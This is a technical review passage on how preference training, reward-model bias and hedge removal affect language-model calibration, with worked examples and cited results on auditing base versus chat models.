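The optimum of preference training multiplies probabilities by an exponential factor, as do the adjustments that Nakkiran and colleagues consider in their work on calibration. Pretraining should already have made any such adjustment that reduces the loss. If a reward then adds another that depends only on how confident the model already was, a calibrated model can only get worse. To avoid this, the reward would have to carry information about which answers are right that the model wasn't already using.

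### Sharpening and tilting

Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15 to three answers, A, B and C. The table shows how three changes affect these probabilities.

| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Raise each probability to the third power and rescale | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Give B a reward bonus of $\beta$ | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
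| Give A a reward bonus of $1.5\beta$ | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Raising the probabilities to a power is sharpening, the same change as lowering the temperature. Someone who knows the power can undo it exactly.

A reward bonus tilts the model's probabilities. It multiplies B's probability by $e$, or about 2.72, before rescaling, which puts B ahead of A. Changing the temperature cannot restore the original order.

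The difference matters when tracing where a false answer came from. If A is false and post-training only sharpened the probabilities, A was already the base model's most likely answer, and post-training only raised its probability. If A is true and B is false, the tilt in the table replaced a true answer with a false one, so post-training introduced the error, even though the base model already gave B a fairly high probability.

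The last row shows why recording only each model's top answer and its probability isn't enough to distinguish a tilt from sharpening. A bonus for A raises its probability to 0.85, exactly as sharpening does. But B was twice as likely as C in the base model and still is after the tilt, whereas sharpening makes it eight times as likely.

Tilting can also make an answer common even if the base model almost never gave it. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) analyses a model whose outputs are nearly always good and an automated judge that mistakenly gives the rare bad ones a higher reward. If the bad outputs have a probability of 1% and their reward is higher by $5\beta$, the formula raises their probability to 60%. The judge would look accurate in an ordinary check, because a sample of the base model's outputs would contain hardly any that it gets wrong.

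A reward can also cause sharpening. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine the two changes in one formula. In the notation used here, it is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

An $\alpha$ above 1 sharpens the reference model's distribution, and the exponential shifts it toward answers with higher reward. The paper shows that the resulting distribution is optimal when the reward includes an extra term $k \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, which grows with the log of the answer's probability in the reference model. Then $\alpha = 1 + k/\beta$, so $k = 2\beta$ gives the third power in the table.

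*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to favour replies to which base models assign higher probability, even when the replies are equally correct. If this holds, a reward model that matched annotators' judgements perfectly would reproduce the preference, and more data wouldn't remove it. Training on that reward would make the model even more likely to give the replies it already tended to give.

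For free-form answers, sharpening can change which answer is most likely. Sharpening keeps the order of whatever it acts on, but in a language model that may be strings rather than answers. Suppose the base model words answer A in five ways, with a probability of 0.11 each, but always words B and C the same way, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15. Cubing each string's probability and rescaling so they sum to 1 lowers A's total from 0.55 to 0.18 and raises B's from 0.30 to 0.73, although nobody rewarded B.

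Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) note in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that sharpening each token separately, by lowering the temperature while a model writes, doesn't have the same effect as sharpening the probabilities of whole replies. The rule that sharpening preserves the preferred answer is therefore safest for multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token.

### Do reward models favour stated confidence?

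The formula takes the reward as given, so explaining overconfidence also requires knowing which answers get high rewards. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. They used RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply. They added an explanation of a 0-to-10 confidence scale to the prompt and a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each reply. High confidence scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low ones were from 0 to 3.

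The most informative test compared reward models' scores for two copies of the same reply, one with high confidence and one with low. A model that rewarded calibration could reasonably prefer high confidence for a good reply, but should prefer low confidence for a bad one. The reward models consistently preferred high confidence for both good and bad replies.

In another test, Leng and colleagues attached high confidence to the worse reply and low confidence to the better one. The reward models then scored the worse reply higher much more often than they did without the confidence lines. Leng and colleagues most closely examined ArmoRM, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, and a version of Tulu 2 7B trained with DPO. A DPO model can act as a reward model because rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant.

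To test whether a bias in reward models causes overconfidence in the models they train, Leng and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward model to reward high confidence on better replies and low confidence on worse ones. They then used it to train Llama 3 8B with PPO. On GSM8K, ECE for stated confidence was 6.44 percentage points lower than with ordinary PPO, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

The new runs also differed from ordinary PPO in their training data, because a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence score. Leng and colleagues controlled for this by running PPO on the same prompts with the original reward model. The resulting model was less well calibrated than the one trained with the corrected reward model, so correcting the reward model did improve calibration.

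This is good evidence about the confidence a model states, but weaker evidence about token-level confidence, because a reward for writing "Confidence: 9" needn't change the probability of the preceding answer. The confidence lines are also artificial. Datasets for training reward models rarely include explicit confidence scores, so the reward models must have generalised from something else, and the experiment doesn't show what that was.

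*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests one possibility. If the base model's confident-sounding replies are more often correct, a reward model will learn to score confident-sounding replies higher, and reinforcement learning will then make the model sound more confident. The same bias would favour a flat assertion over a hedged reply with the same content.

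### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, propose a cause that applies more directly to token probabilities. They call it preference collapse. A model trained on a pair of answers, $y_w$ (preferred) and $y_l$ (rejected), ends up favouring the preferred one more strongly than people do:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > \Pr(y_w \succ y_l \mid x).$$

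The right-hand side is the share of people who prefer $y_w$.

The formula for the optimum shows how a moderate preference can become near certainty even when the reward model is perfectly accurate. In most reward models, the probability that people prefer one answer to another is $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the difference in reward and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. If 70% of people prefer A to B, the difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the optimum gives A exactly 70% when $\beta = 1$, but 99.98% when $\beta = 0.1$. An earlier paper from the same group, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), also attributes the bias to KL regularization and describes preference collapse as its extreme case.

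Sparse data can make the effect stronger. The DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

If a dataset contained many judgements of the same pair and 70% favoured $y_w$, the average loss would be lowest at a finite gap between the two responses. With only one judgement per pair, the observed preference is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. How large the gap gets then depends on when training stops and how much the gradients from different pairs interfere with each other.

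Xiao and colleagues claim that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. This is plausible, but their main experiments start with four models that are already overconfident and test ways to reduce the overconfidence. They don't isolate the effect by, for example, varying the strength of the collapse on preference pairs and checking whether calibration on multiple-choice questions changes with it.

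The paper's choice of models is another reason for caution. It describes poor calibration as a universal problem in preference-trained models, but it uses these four partly because they were badly calibrated. It leaves out the official Llama 3.1 8B because that model had decent calibration in the paper's tests.

The success of their repair doesn't show what caused the miscalibration either. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using cross-entropy on the correct letter. On new questions from the same datasets, the ECE of Tulu, a DPO version of Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 0.195 to 0.024. According to the theory of local loss optimality, training with cross-entropy should improve calibration regardless of what damaged it, so this result fits preference collapse and most of the other explanations equally well.

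### Fine-tuning on facts the model does or doesn't know

Supervised fine-tuning can also contribute to overconfidence, and one proposal is that its effect depends on what the model already knows. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues on how prior knowledge might lead to poor calibration in fine-tuned models.

If a training example repeats a fact to which the model already assigns 95% probability, raising that probability toward 100% still reduces the loss. The model learns little except to be more certain, and the extra certainty may spread to questions where it is less justified. If an example contains a fact the model hasn't learned, training raises the probability of a specific answer that nothing else in the model supports. The model may then learn to give definite answers to similar questions, even when it can only guess.

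Either effect should grow with repeated passes through the same examples, as the miscalibration did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

Xiao and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. When they trained Tulu only on the letters of the correct answers, its accuracy rose slightly, from 62% to 64%, and its calibration became very good. In a second version, they also trained on the text of the questions and added a term to the loss that discouraged miscalibration. Accuracy rose to 83%, but expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.090. When they removed that term, accuracy reached 90% and calibration was poor.

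The runs that improved accuracy most therefore had the worst calibration of the three. But Xiao and colleagues didn't separate questions the model could already answer from those it couldn't. The proposal has much less support than the bias in reward models. Testing it properly would require an experiment with known and unknown facts in separate training sets.

### How well does the formula describe real training?

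Dandapanthula and colleagues call the exponential tilt a "simplifying assumption" about post-training. One problem is that we can write almost any change as a tilt by choosing a reward that explains the difference between the model's probabilities before and after training. The formula makes a real prediction only when we know the reward the developers used.

The formula also requires a KL penalty, and Matrenok and colleagues note that some recent methods for tasks with checkable answers leave it out. Without the penalty, any model that always gives an answer with the highest reward is optimal, and the formula no longer determines how the model divides its probability among equally good answers.

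Chance can determine which answer training favors. In a small simulation, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) started with three equally likely correct answers and trained with GRPO. In each of the five runs, one answer took over, but it wasn't always the same one. By chance, the model produces one answer slightly more often, training reinforces it, and the model produces it even more often. In such a case, a chat model's certainty would reflect neither its knowledge nor what the developers rewarded.

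A KL penalty prevents this with some algorithms but not others. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reports a similar simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions. GRPO kept both groups whenever there was a KL penalty. A self-distillation method, in which a model learns from its own successful outputs, collapsed onto the group to which the starting model gave slightly more probability, however strong the penalty was.

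*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical reason why a weak penalty may fail. A real network may be unable to represent the ideal optimum. When $\beta$ is small, the best achievable model may be one that repeats a few valid outputs, because that model still earns nearly the full reward.

Chance also affects which correct answers training reinforces. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning raises the probability of correct outputs in proportion to their probability in the base model. The paper presents this as a cause of sharpening, but a proportional gain would leave the ratios between correct outputs unchanged, as an ordinary tilt does. Its other result departs more clearly from the formula. Correct outputs that were more likely to begin with are also more likely to gain any probability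 at all, so rare ones can go unreinforced even though they would have earned a reward.

Tomihari finds another source of sharpening in how networks learn. Part of each update depends on how similar the network's internal representations of two texts are, and these representations are often quite similar. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was 0.61 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5 3B. When no similarity is negative, this part of the update favours the token the model has just produced over every other token, even in unrelated texts. A model mostly produces tokens it already finds likely, so positive rewards tend to strengthen its existing preferences. The other part of the update, however, can distinguish between texts more finely.

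Preference training can make a model's writing collapse in a way that the usual measurements don't detect. *ECHO* (2026) studied models from 17 base-model lineages and traced some failures to a shift in the final internal state from which a model computes its token probabilities. A ranking loss depends on the difference between preferred and rejected replies, so it barely penalised this shift, which was common to both. The models could therefore still rank replies well while their own writing collapsed. Across runs, ranking accuracy was negatively correlated with an external judge's scores (−0.78).

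These mechanisms mostly push towards concentration, but real models don't always become more concentrated. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are too diverse on some datasets. Showing that a particular chat model is sharper than its base model requires measuring both.

Sharpening is not the only effect of post-training. Matrenok and colleagues cite two 2025 studies to support the view that it is the main effect of reinforcement learning for reasoning. Here the word has a slightly different sense, referring to training that makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but often reduces the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. Mittal and colleagues tested how much sharpening can achieve alone by running the same reinforcement learning procedure with two rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for a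 reply to which the starting model assigned high probability.

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 3B reached 66.9% when rewarded for correct answers. When rewarded for likely replies, it peaked at 63.5% but fell to 19.6% by the end of training, because the most likely replies tended to be too short. Sharpening can therefore come close to the gains from rewarding correct answers on some problems, but it is unstable. The starting models had already been post-trained and the tasks were mathematical, so the result is little evidence of how much of a chat model's overconfidence on factual questions comes from sharpening.

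Temperature corrections are a more direct test for multiple-choice questions. If post-training had sharpened a calibrated base model by the same amount on every question, one temperature would fully restore its calibration. Xiao and colleagues fitted one temperature per model on a mixture of MMLU, MedMCQA (medical exam questions) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). They tested each temperature on new questions from the same mixture and on ARC-Challenge, a different set of science questions.

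| Model | ECE on the mixture, before | After | ECE on ARC-Challenge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.121 | 0.068 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.085 | 0.022 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.133 | 0.116 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.099 |

On the mixture, the correction removed 42% to 60% of the error, compared with the roughly 80% that Luo and colleagues removed on MMLU alone. The models differ, but a mixture is also a harder test because each dataset may need its own temperature. On ARC-Challenge, the same correction removed 74% of Vicuna's error but only 12% of Olmo's.

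Uniform sharpening is therefore a fair approximation for some models on some benchmarks, and a poor one for others. The remaining error could come from tilting, from sharpening that varies by kind of question, or from miscalibration already in the base model. To estimate how much post-training has inflated a model's confidence in a particular falsehood, a researcher would have to measure the shift on questions of the same kind, in the same pair of models.

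## How does a half-believed answer become a flat assertion, and how does that mislead the comparison?

A half-believed answer is one that a base model gives a middling probability, roughly 0.4 to 0.7, but can still state without qualification. If the model gives "15 June" a probability of 55% as someone's birthday, about half of its replies are just "15 June". Its uncertainty shows only in the other replies, which give different dates or say that the date is unknown.

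Post-training can turn a half-believed answer into one that the chat model asserts almost every time. It can do this by making replies agree with each other, reducing the probability of hedged replies, or making a different answer the most likely one. These changes can look identical to someone tracing a chat model's falsehood to its origin, but only the last means that post-training introduced the false content.

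### Replies that stop varying

Suppose someone asks the base model for the birthday ten times, and each reply has a 55% chance of being "15 June". The chance that all ten replies give that date is 0.55 to the tenth power, or about 0.25%. If sharpening raises the probability of that date to 95%, the chance rises to about 60%. Any single reply reads the same from either model, so the change shows only in the spread of repeated replies.

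*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten replies at temperature 1 to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped replies whose text overlapped enough. All ten replies fell into one group on 1.0% of the questions for the base version of Qwen3 14B and on 28.5% for the chat version. Sampled confidence is 100% on every such question, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones among them.

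The effect is much smaller in other model families. The rate was 5.5% for the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B and 0.5% for Tulu 3, which is based on Llama 3.1 8B. In the Zephyr lineage, it rose from zero in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Nakkiran and colleagues also found that DPO caused most of the loss of calibration in this lineage. The studies used different questions, but together they suggest that a model can become clearly overconfident long before all its replies agree.

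The gap between 1.0% and 28.5% probably overstates how much Qwen3's uncertainty fell, because the grouping depends on wording. If a base model gives the same fact in several wordings, its replies count as varied. Chat models use more uniform wording, so some of the increase must reflect style. When Liu grouped replies by meaning, using numerical representations of the text, the chat model's rate on all 790 TruthfulQA questions rose from 40% to 79%. All the comparisons between models, however, use text overlap.

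Reply length may matter for the same reason. In a test on 50 questions, the rate fell from 32% to 8% when the reply limit rose from 40 to 200 tokens, but the rate was still 33.5% in a larger run at 200 tokens. The study was also done by one independent researcher, using models compressed to 4-bit weights. It is good evidence that some chat models repeat themselves far more than their base models do, but weaker evidence of how much more.

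In a small test, raising the sampling temperature to 1.5 didn't restore the variety, and all the replies still agreed on 38% of the questions. This isn't surprising if the sharpening was strong, since the RLHF model that Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022 needed a temperature of 2.5 to largely correct its calibration.

### Hedged replies that disappear

A base model can also express doubt within a single reply, with phrases such as "I don't know" or "I'm not sure." In a constructed example, a base model asserts the truth with probability 0.20, asserts one particular falsehood with probability 0.35 and hedges with probability 0.45. The reward for hedging is $3\beta$ lower than the reward for either assertion, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty.

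At the optimum of preference training, this multiplies the probability of hedging by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, before rescaling. The total before rescaling is

$$0.20 + 0.35 + 0.45\,e^{-3} \approx 0.572,$$

so the probability of the false assertion becomes 0.35 / 0.572, or about 0.61. The table gives the result for other penalties too.

| Penalty on hedging | True assertion | False assertion | Hedge |
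|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| $3\beta$ | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Unlimited | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0 |

The false assertion is 1.75 times as likely as the true one in every row. When the model asserts one of the two answers, it is right 36% of the time, both before and after training. Training only makes it assert an answer much more often, so both true and false assertions become more frequent.

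An auditor who compares the most common reply from each model would find that the base model hedges and the chat model asserts a falsehood. Post-training removed the hedge, but the base model already preferred the false answer whenever it gave one. The auditor could easily miss this and conclude that post-training taught the model something false. The missing hedge is still a post-training distortion, meaning a difference, caused by post-training, between what the chat model asserts and what its knowledge supports.

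Sharpening alone wouldn't have made the hedges disappear. Hedging is the base model's most likely kind of reply, so raising the three probabilities to the third power and rescaling would increase its probability to 0.64 and lower that of the false assertion to 0.30. Something in training must therefore have counted against hedging.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading language models, which gives no credit for "I don't know", leads them to state half-believed answers as flat assertions. If a model's best guess has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none. So abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is.

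"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where another language model grades replies from 1 to 10. Even there, the scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing a falsehood.

As a remedy, they propose stating a confidence target $t$ in each question and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then earns

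$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points on average, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs one point. With a target of 90%, it costs nine. A model that was 64% sure of its best guess should answer under the first rule and abstain under the second.

Grading answers as right or wrong could remove hedges and also favour one assertion over another. Suppose that on many questions like the one in the table, the base model's preferred assertion is right 64% of the time and its other assertion 36% of the time, and the model can't distinguish between these questions. The average rewards are then 0.64 for the preferred assertion, 0.36 for the other and zero for hedging. With $\beta = 0.2$, the optimum gives the preferred assertion a probability of 0.83, even on the questions where it is false. An unlimited penalty on hedging would give it only 0.64,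 because that penalty wouldn't favour either assertion.

The argument about grading explains why developers might train hedging away. It doesn't measure how strongly they do so, because Kalai and colleagues examine how benchmarks award points, and a benchmark score isn't necessarily the training reward. They also cite evidence that RLHF and DPO have reduced some kinds of falsehood, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. The bias that Leng and colleagues found in reward models is closer to the training signal, but it concerns numerical confidence scores rather than ordinary hedges. The $3\beta$ penalty in the example is therefore only an illustration.

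A base model's hedges aren't a reliable sign of what it hasn't learned, either. In Kalai and colleagues' theory of arbitrary facts, the training text answers each question with some probability and otherwise contains "I don't know". A base model that imitated this text perfectly would hedge as often as the writers did, even on questions where it had learned the answer. If chat training then removed the hedges on those questions, the model would sound more confident without losing any hedges that reflected real uncertainty.

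An auditor has to record hedges separately from wrong answers to notice that hedges have disappeared. Yang and colleagues do this with a category for questions that a model declined before training and answered wrongly afterwards. Their prudence score measures how often the trained version says it doesn't know, among the questions that neither version answered correctly. Training that replaces hedges with false assertions lowers this score.

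They also found that models occasionally express uncertainty and give the correct answer in the same reply. They count such a reply as correct when they measure accuracy, but they count an equally uncertain reply with a wrong answer as "I don't know". An auditor who adopted both rules would conclude that the model knew the first answer and was being cautious about the second, even though it expressed the same doubt both times.

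### A different answer comes first

In the hedging example, no penalty on hedges could put the true answer ahead of the false one. A difference in reward between the two answers could. If the base model gives answers A and B probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, with A ahead, then B overtakes A when its reward is higher by more than

$$\beta \ln \frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

This threshold is only $0.2\beta$ if A has 55% and B has 45%, but it is $2.9\beta$ if A has 95% and B has 5%. A half-believed answer is therefore the easiest to displace. A slight bias in the reward model could reverse the order of two answers that had nearly equal probability in the base model, but the same bias would have no visible effect on a fact to which the base model gave a very high probability.

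The new leading answer may be true or false. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an accuracy gain of about six percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B on an unchanged prompt, but this net gain doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. It could mean 6% of the answers went from wrong to right and none got worse, or 16% went from wrong to right and 10% went from right to wrong.

For this reason, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count changes question by question. They call a change from right to wrong "forgetting" and a change from wrong to right "backward transfer". They argue that facts aren't interchangeable, so remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. A study of falsehoods needs the same separation, because the questions that went from right to wrong are the ones where post-training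 might have caused the error.

Comparing the models' most common replies can't show whether the chat model asserts a falsehood because post-training removed hedging or because it made the false answer more likely than the true one. In both cases, the falsehood is the chat model's most common reply and wasn't the base model's. Comparing how likely the base model was to assert each answer distinguishes the two cases. If the false answer was already more likely, the preference came from the base model, but if the true answer was more likely, post-training reversed the order.

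### What a single reply from each model shows

The simplest comparison takes one reply from each model and checks whether it is true. A hypothetical example shows that this can be badly misleading for half-believed answers, even when post-training has not changed how the model ranks the possible answers.

Suppose a base model answers 1,000 questions with two options each, and gives its preferred option a probability of 0.6 every time. It is perfectly calibrated, so the preferred option is right on 600 questions and wrong on 400. Post-training then raises that probability to 0.95 on every question. The chat model still prefers the same options, and it has neither gained nor lost any knowledge.

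An auditor draws one independent reply from each model. The base model can be right and the chat model wrong in two ways. On the 600 questions where the preferred option is right, the base model must choose it and the chat model must choose the other. On the remaining 400, the base model must choose the less likely option and the chat model the preferred one. The expected number of such questions is

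$$600 \times 0.6 \times 0.05 \;+\; 400 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \;=\; 18 + 152 \;=\; 170.$$

The opposite pattern, with the base model wrong and the chat model right, is more common:

$$600 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \;+\; 400 \times 0.6 \times 0.05 \;=\; 228 + 12 \;=\; 240.$$

The same method gives the other two groups.

| | Chat model right | Chat model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model right | 350 | 170 | 520 |
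| Base model wrong | 240 | 240 | 480 |
| Total | 590 | 410 | 1,000 |

Post-training introduced none of the chat model's falsehoods, which number about 410. A naive auditor would conclude that it introduced 41% of them, because the base model gave the true answer on about 170 of those questions. On 152 of the 170, both models assign a higher probability to the false option, and the base model happened to give its less likely answer.

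Accuracy rises from 52% to 59% only because the chat model chooses its preferred option more consistently, and that option is right more often than not. The auditor would also mistake this rise for a gain in knowledge and believe that post-training had corrected 240 answers.

Comparing the models' preferred answers instead of single replies flags no questions. Both models prefer the right option on the same 600 questions and the wrong option on the same 400, so all 400 errors were already present in the base model.

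An auditor who can only sample needs many replies to identify the preferred answer reliably. If the base model gives that answer a probability of 0.6, a majority vote over 11 replies would misidentify it about a quarter of the time, and one over 101 replies about 2% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, it is easier to read the probabilities directly.

Much of the problem comes from sampling rather than sharpening. If the auditor drew two independent replies to each question from the unchanged base model, the first would be right and the second wrong on about 240 questions, and the reverse would happen on about 240 others. If the auditor mistook the second set of replies for a chat model's, they would blame post-training for about 240 errors, although there had been no post-training.

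Sharpening reduces that number to 170, but it makes the mistake more convincing. The changes no longer balance, so the chat model appears to have improved on some questions and lost knowledge on others. If the auditor checks a false answer by asking the chat model again, the model will usually repeat it, so the falsehood looks like a settled belief. A single true reply from the base model then looks like evidence that the base model had knowledge that the chat model lacks.

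The example uses a large amount of sharpening, equivalent to raising the base model's probabilities to a power of about 7. The power of 2.5 implied by Kadavath and colleagues' correction would raise 0.6 to only 0.73. With that milder change, the base model would be right on 213 of the chat model's 453 falsehoods, or 47%. A real set of questions would also include some for which the base model gives the correct answer a high probability, and these would produce very few false alarms.

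Single replies can also hide errors that post-training caused. Suppose the base model gives the truth a probability of 0.6 on 100 other questions. The reward then reversed the order, so the chat model gives the falsehood a probability of 0.95 and states it on about 95 of them. The base model's single reply is true on 57 of those 95 and false on the other 38. The auditor would attribute the chat model's errors on those 38 to ignorance, although post-training caused them all.

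Someone using this comparison would therefore attribute 41% of the falsehoods to post-training when it introduced none of them, and 60% when it introduced all of them. Because these results are so close, the test is weak evidence of where any particular falsehood came from. Comparing preferred answers instead would flag none of the questions in the first case and all of them in the second.

In free-form answers, the same problem can make post-training look more effective than it is. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reason step by step on grade-school mathematics, the right answer is often only slightly more likely than the next most likely answer. A single reply could therefore easily be wrong. If the chat model gave the right answer more consistently, an auditor might think that post-training had taught it to do the mathematics.

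### Correcting for lucky guesses

Harmon and colleagues saw that guessing could produce false signs of forgetting, and they devised a correction. They assume that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses uniformly among its $k$ options. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there is then, on average, one lucky guess. If accuracy is $a_{\text{pre}}$ before post-training and $a_{\text{post}}$ after it, the share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is

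$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1 - a_{\text{post}}).$$

They subtract this from the observed share and set any negative result to zero. The chance term for changes from wrong to right is the same product.

In the example with two options, the chance term is 0.48 × 0.41, or about 197 questions in 1,000. That is more than the 170 observed changes from right to wrong, so the corrected measure rightly shows no forgetting. But 240 questions went from wrong to right, and subtracting 197 leaves 43 apparent gains even though the model learned nothing.

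The correction works less well if each question has four options and the model can rule out two of them. If it still splits its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between the other two, all the counts in the table stay the same, but the chance term falls to a third of its previous value, about 66 questions. The corrected measure would then show 104 forgotten answers and 174 gains, although post-training caused neither.

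The error comes from assuming that every question is either known or a uniform guess, when a half-believed answer is neither. This matters for benchmarks such as MMLU, where a model can often rule out some options without identifying the correct one. Harmon and colleagues state this assumption openly and warn that a change from right to wrong may mean that a model still has the answer but no longer produces it.

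They applied the method to nearly 30 combinations of models and training, using 12 benchmarks and sampled replies. Instruction tuning, the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant, caused low to moderate forgetting, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models forgot less. Half-believed answers could explain part of this pattern, because larger models probably hold more facts firmly and so produce fewer accidental changes. Accidental changes would tend to inflate the measured forgetting, so the results still suggest that the models did not lose knowledge wholesale.

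### Differences that come from the prompt

All these calculations assume that both models face the same task. But an auditor often has to prompt them differently, and this can create differences unrelated to knowledge or calibration, or hide real ones.

A base model may fail to answer when a question is put in a chat template. If the auditor counts its broken reply as wrong, a false answer from the chat model looks like an error inherited from the base model, even if the base model could have answered correctly without the template. The template also changes the chat model's answers. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, it raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy by about three points, so the same weights must have given different answers to at least about 3% of the questions.

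Auditors often show a base model some worked examples first, since it hasn't learned to follow instructions. Harmon and colleagues gave such examples only to the base models, purely to teach them the answer format. They also had to stop some base models from writing more questions after answering. These precautions are sensible, but the examples can also help the base model find the right answer. If they do, and the chat model gets no examples, some of the chat model's errors will look like forgetting.

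Examples could also make the base model hedge less if each one gives a short, definite answer. The auditor might then miss that post-training had removed hedges from the chat model. Nakkiran and colleagues gave five worked examples to every model, base or chat. This makes the comparison fairer, although the chat model's replies may then differ from what users normally see.

Telling both models that they may decline to answer isn't enough. Yang and colleagues tried a prompt that allows "I don't know" and noted that its effect depends on how well a model follows instructions. The effect also varies with the wording. A base model that ignores the instruction and guesses may be no more certain than a chat model that follows it and declines.

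Answer extraction can cause similar errors. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained to write code put their answers inside Python programs, where a grader could easily miss them. Other models were supposed to choose a letter but gave a number when the options were numbers. A grader that expects a letter would mark such a reply wrong even if the number was right, so the model would seem to have forgotten the answer.

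Token probabilities can also mislead, because a chat model's reply may begin with a word such as "Certainly" instead of the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that chat models' first-token probabilities often don't match the answers they write.

Suppose a chat model gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.90 as its first token, and the letters A to D share the remaining 0.10, with half of it on B. An auditor who looks only at the letters and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 would conclude that the model answers B with 50% confidence. But after writing "Certainly" and a few more words, the same model might answer A with 97% confidence. If the base model also answers A, the auditor would report a change of answer that never happened and underestimate the chat model's confidence.

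To prevent this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues started the chat model's reply with "Answer:", which also ended the base model's prompt, so that they could read both models' probabilities at the same point in the answer.

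## Does the confidence a chat model states still track its accuracy?

When a chat model gives the same false answer in every reply, neither its token probabilities nor repeated sampling shows much uncertainty. An auditor can also ask the model how sure it is. A model might give "15 June" as a birthday in nine replies out of ten and still put its confidence at 60%. If these stated confidences tracked accuracy, the auditor could use them to find answers the model is uncertain about without the base model.

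A chat model's stated confidence still tracks its accuracy to some extent, but less well than early results suggested. When the model judges its own answers, its stated confidence is often closer to its accuracy than its token probabilities are. But stated confidence is usually still too high, and it often only weakly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### The early case for asking

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA. The simplest prompt asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. None of the models had extra training for this task.

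The companies behind the closed models often didn't provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues compared verbalized confidence with confidence estimated from ten sampled answers to each question. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for both methods.

| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
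| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

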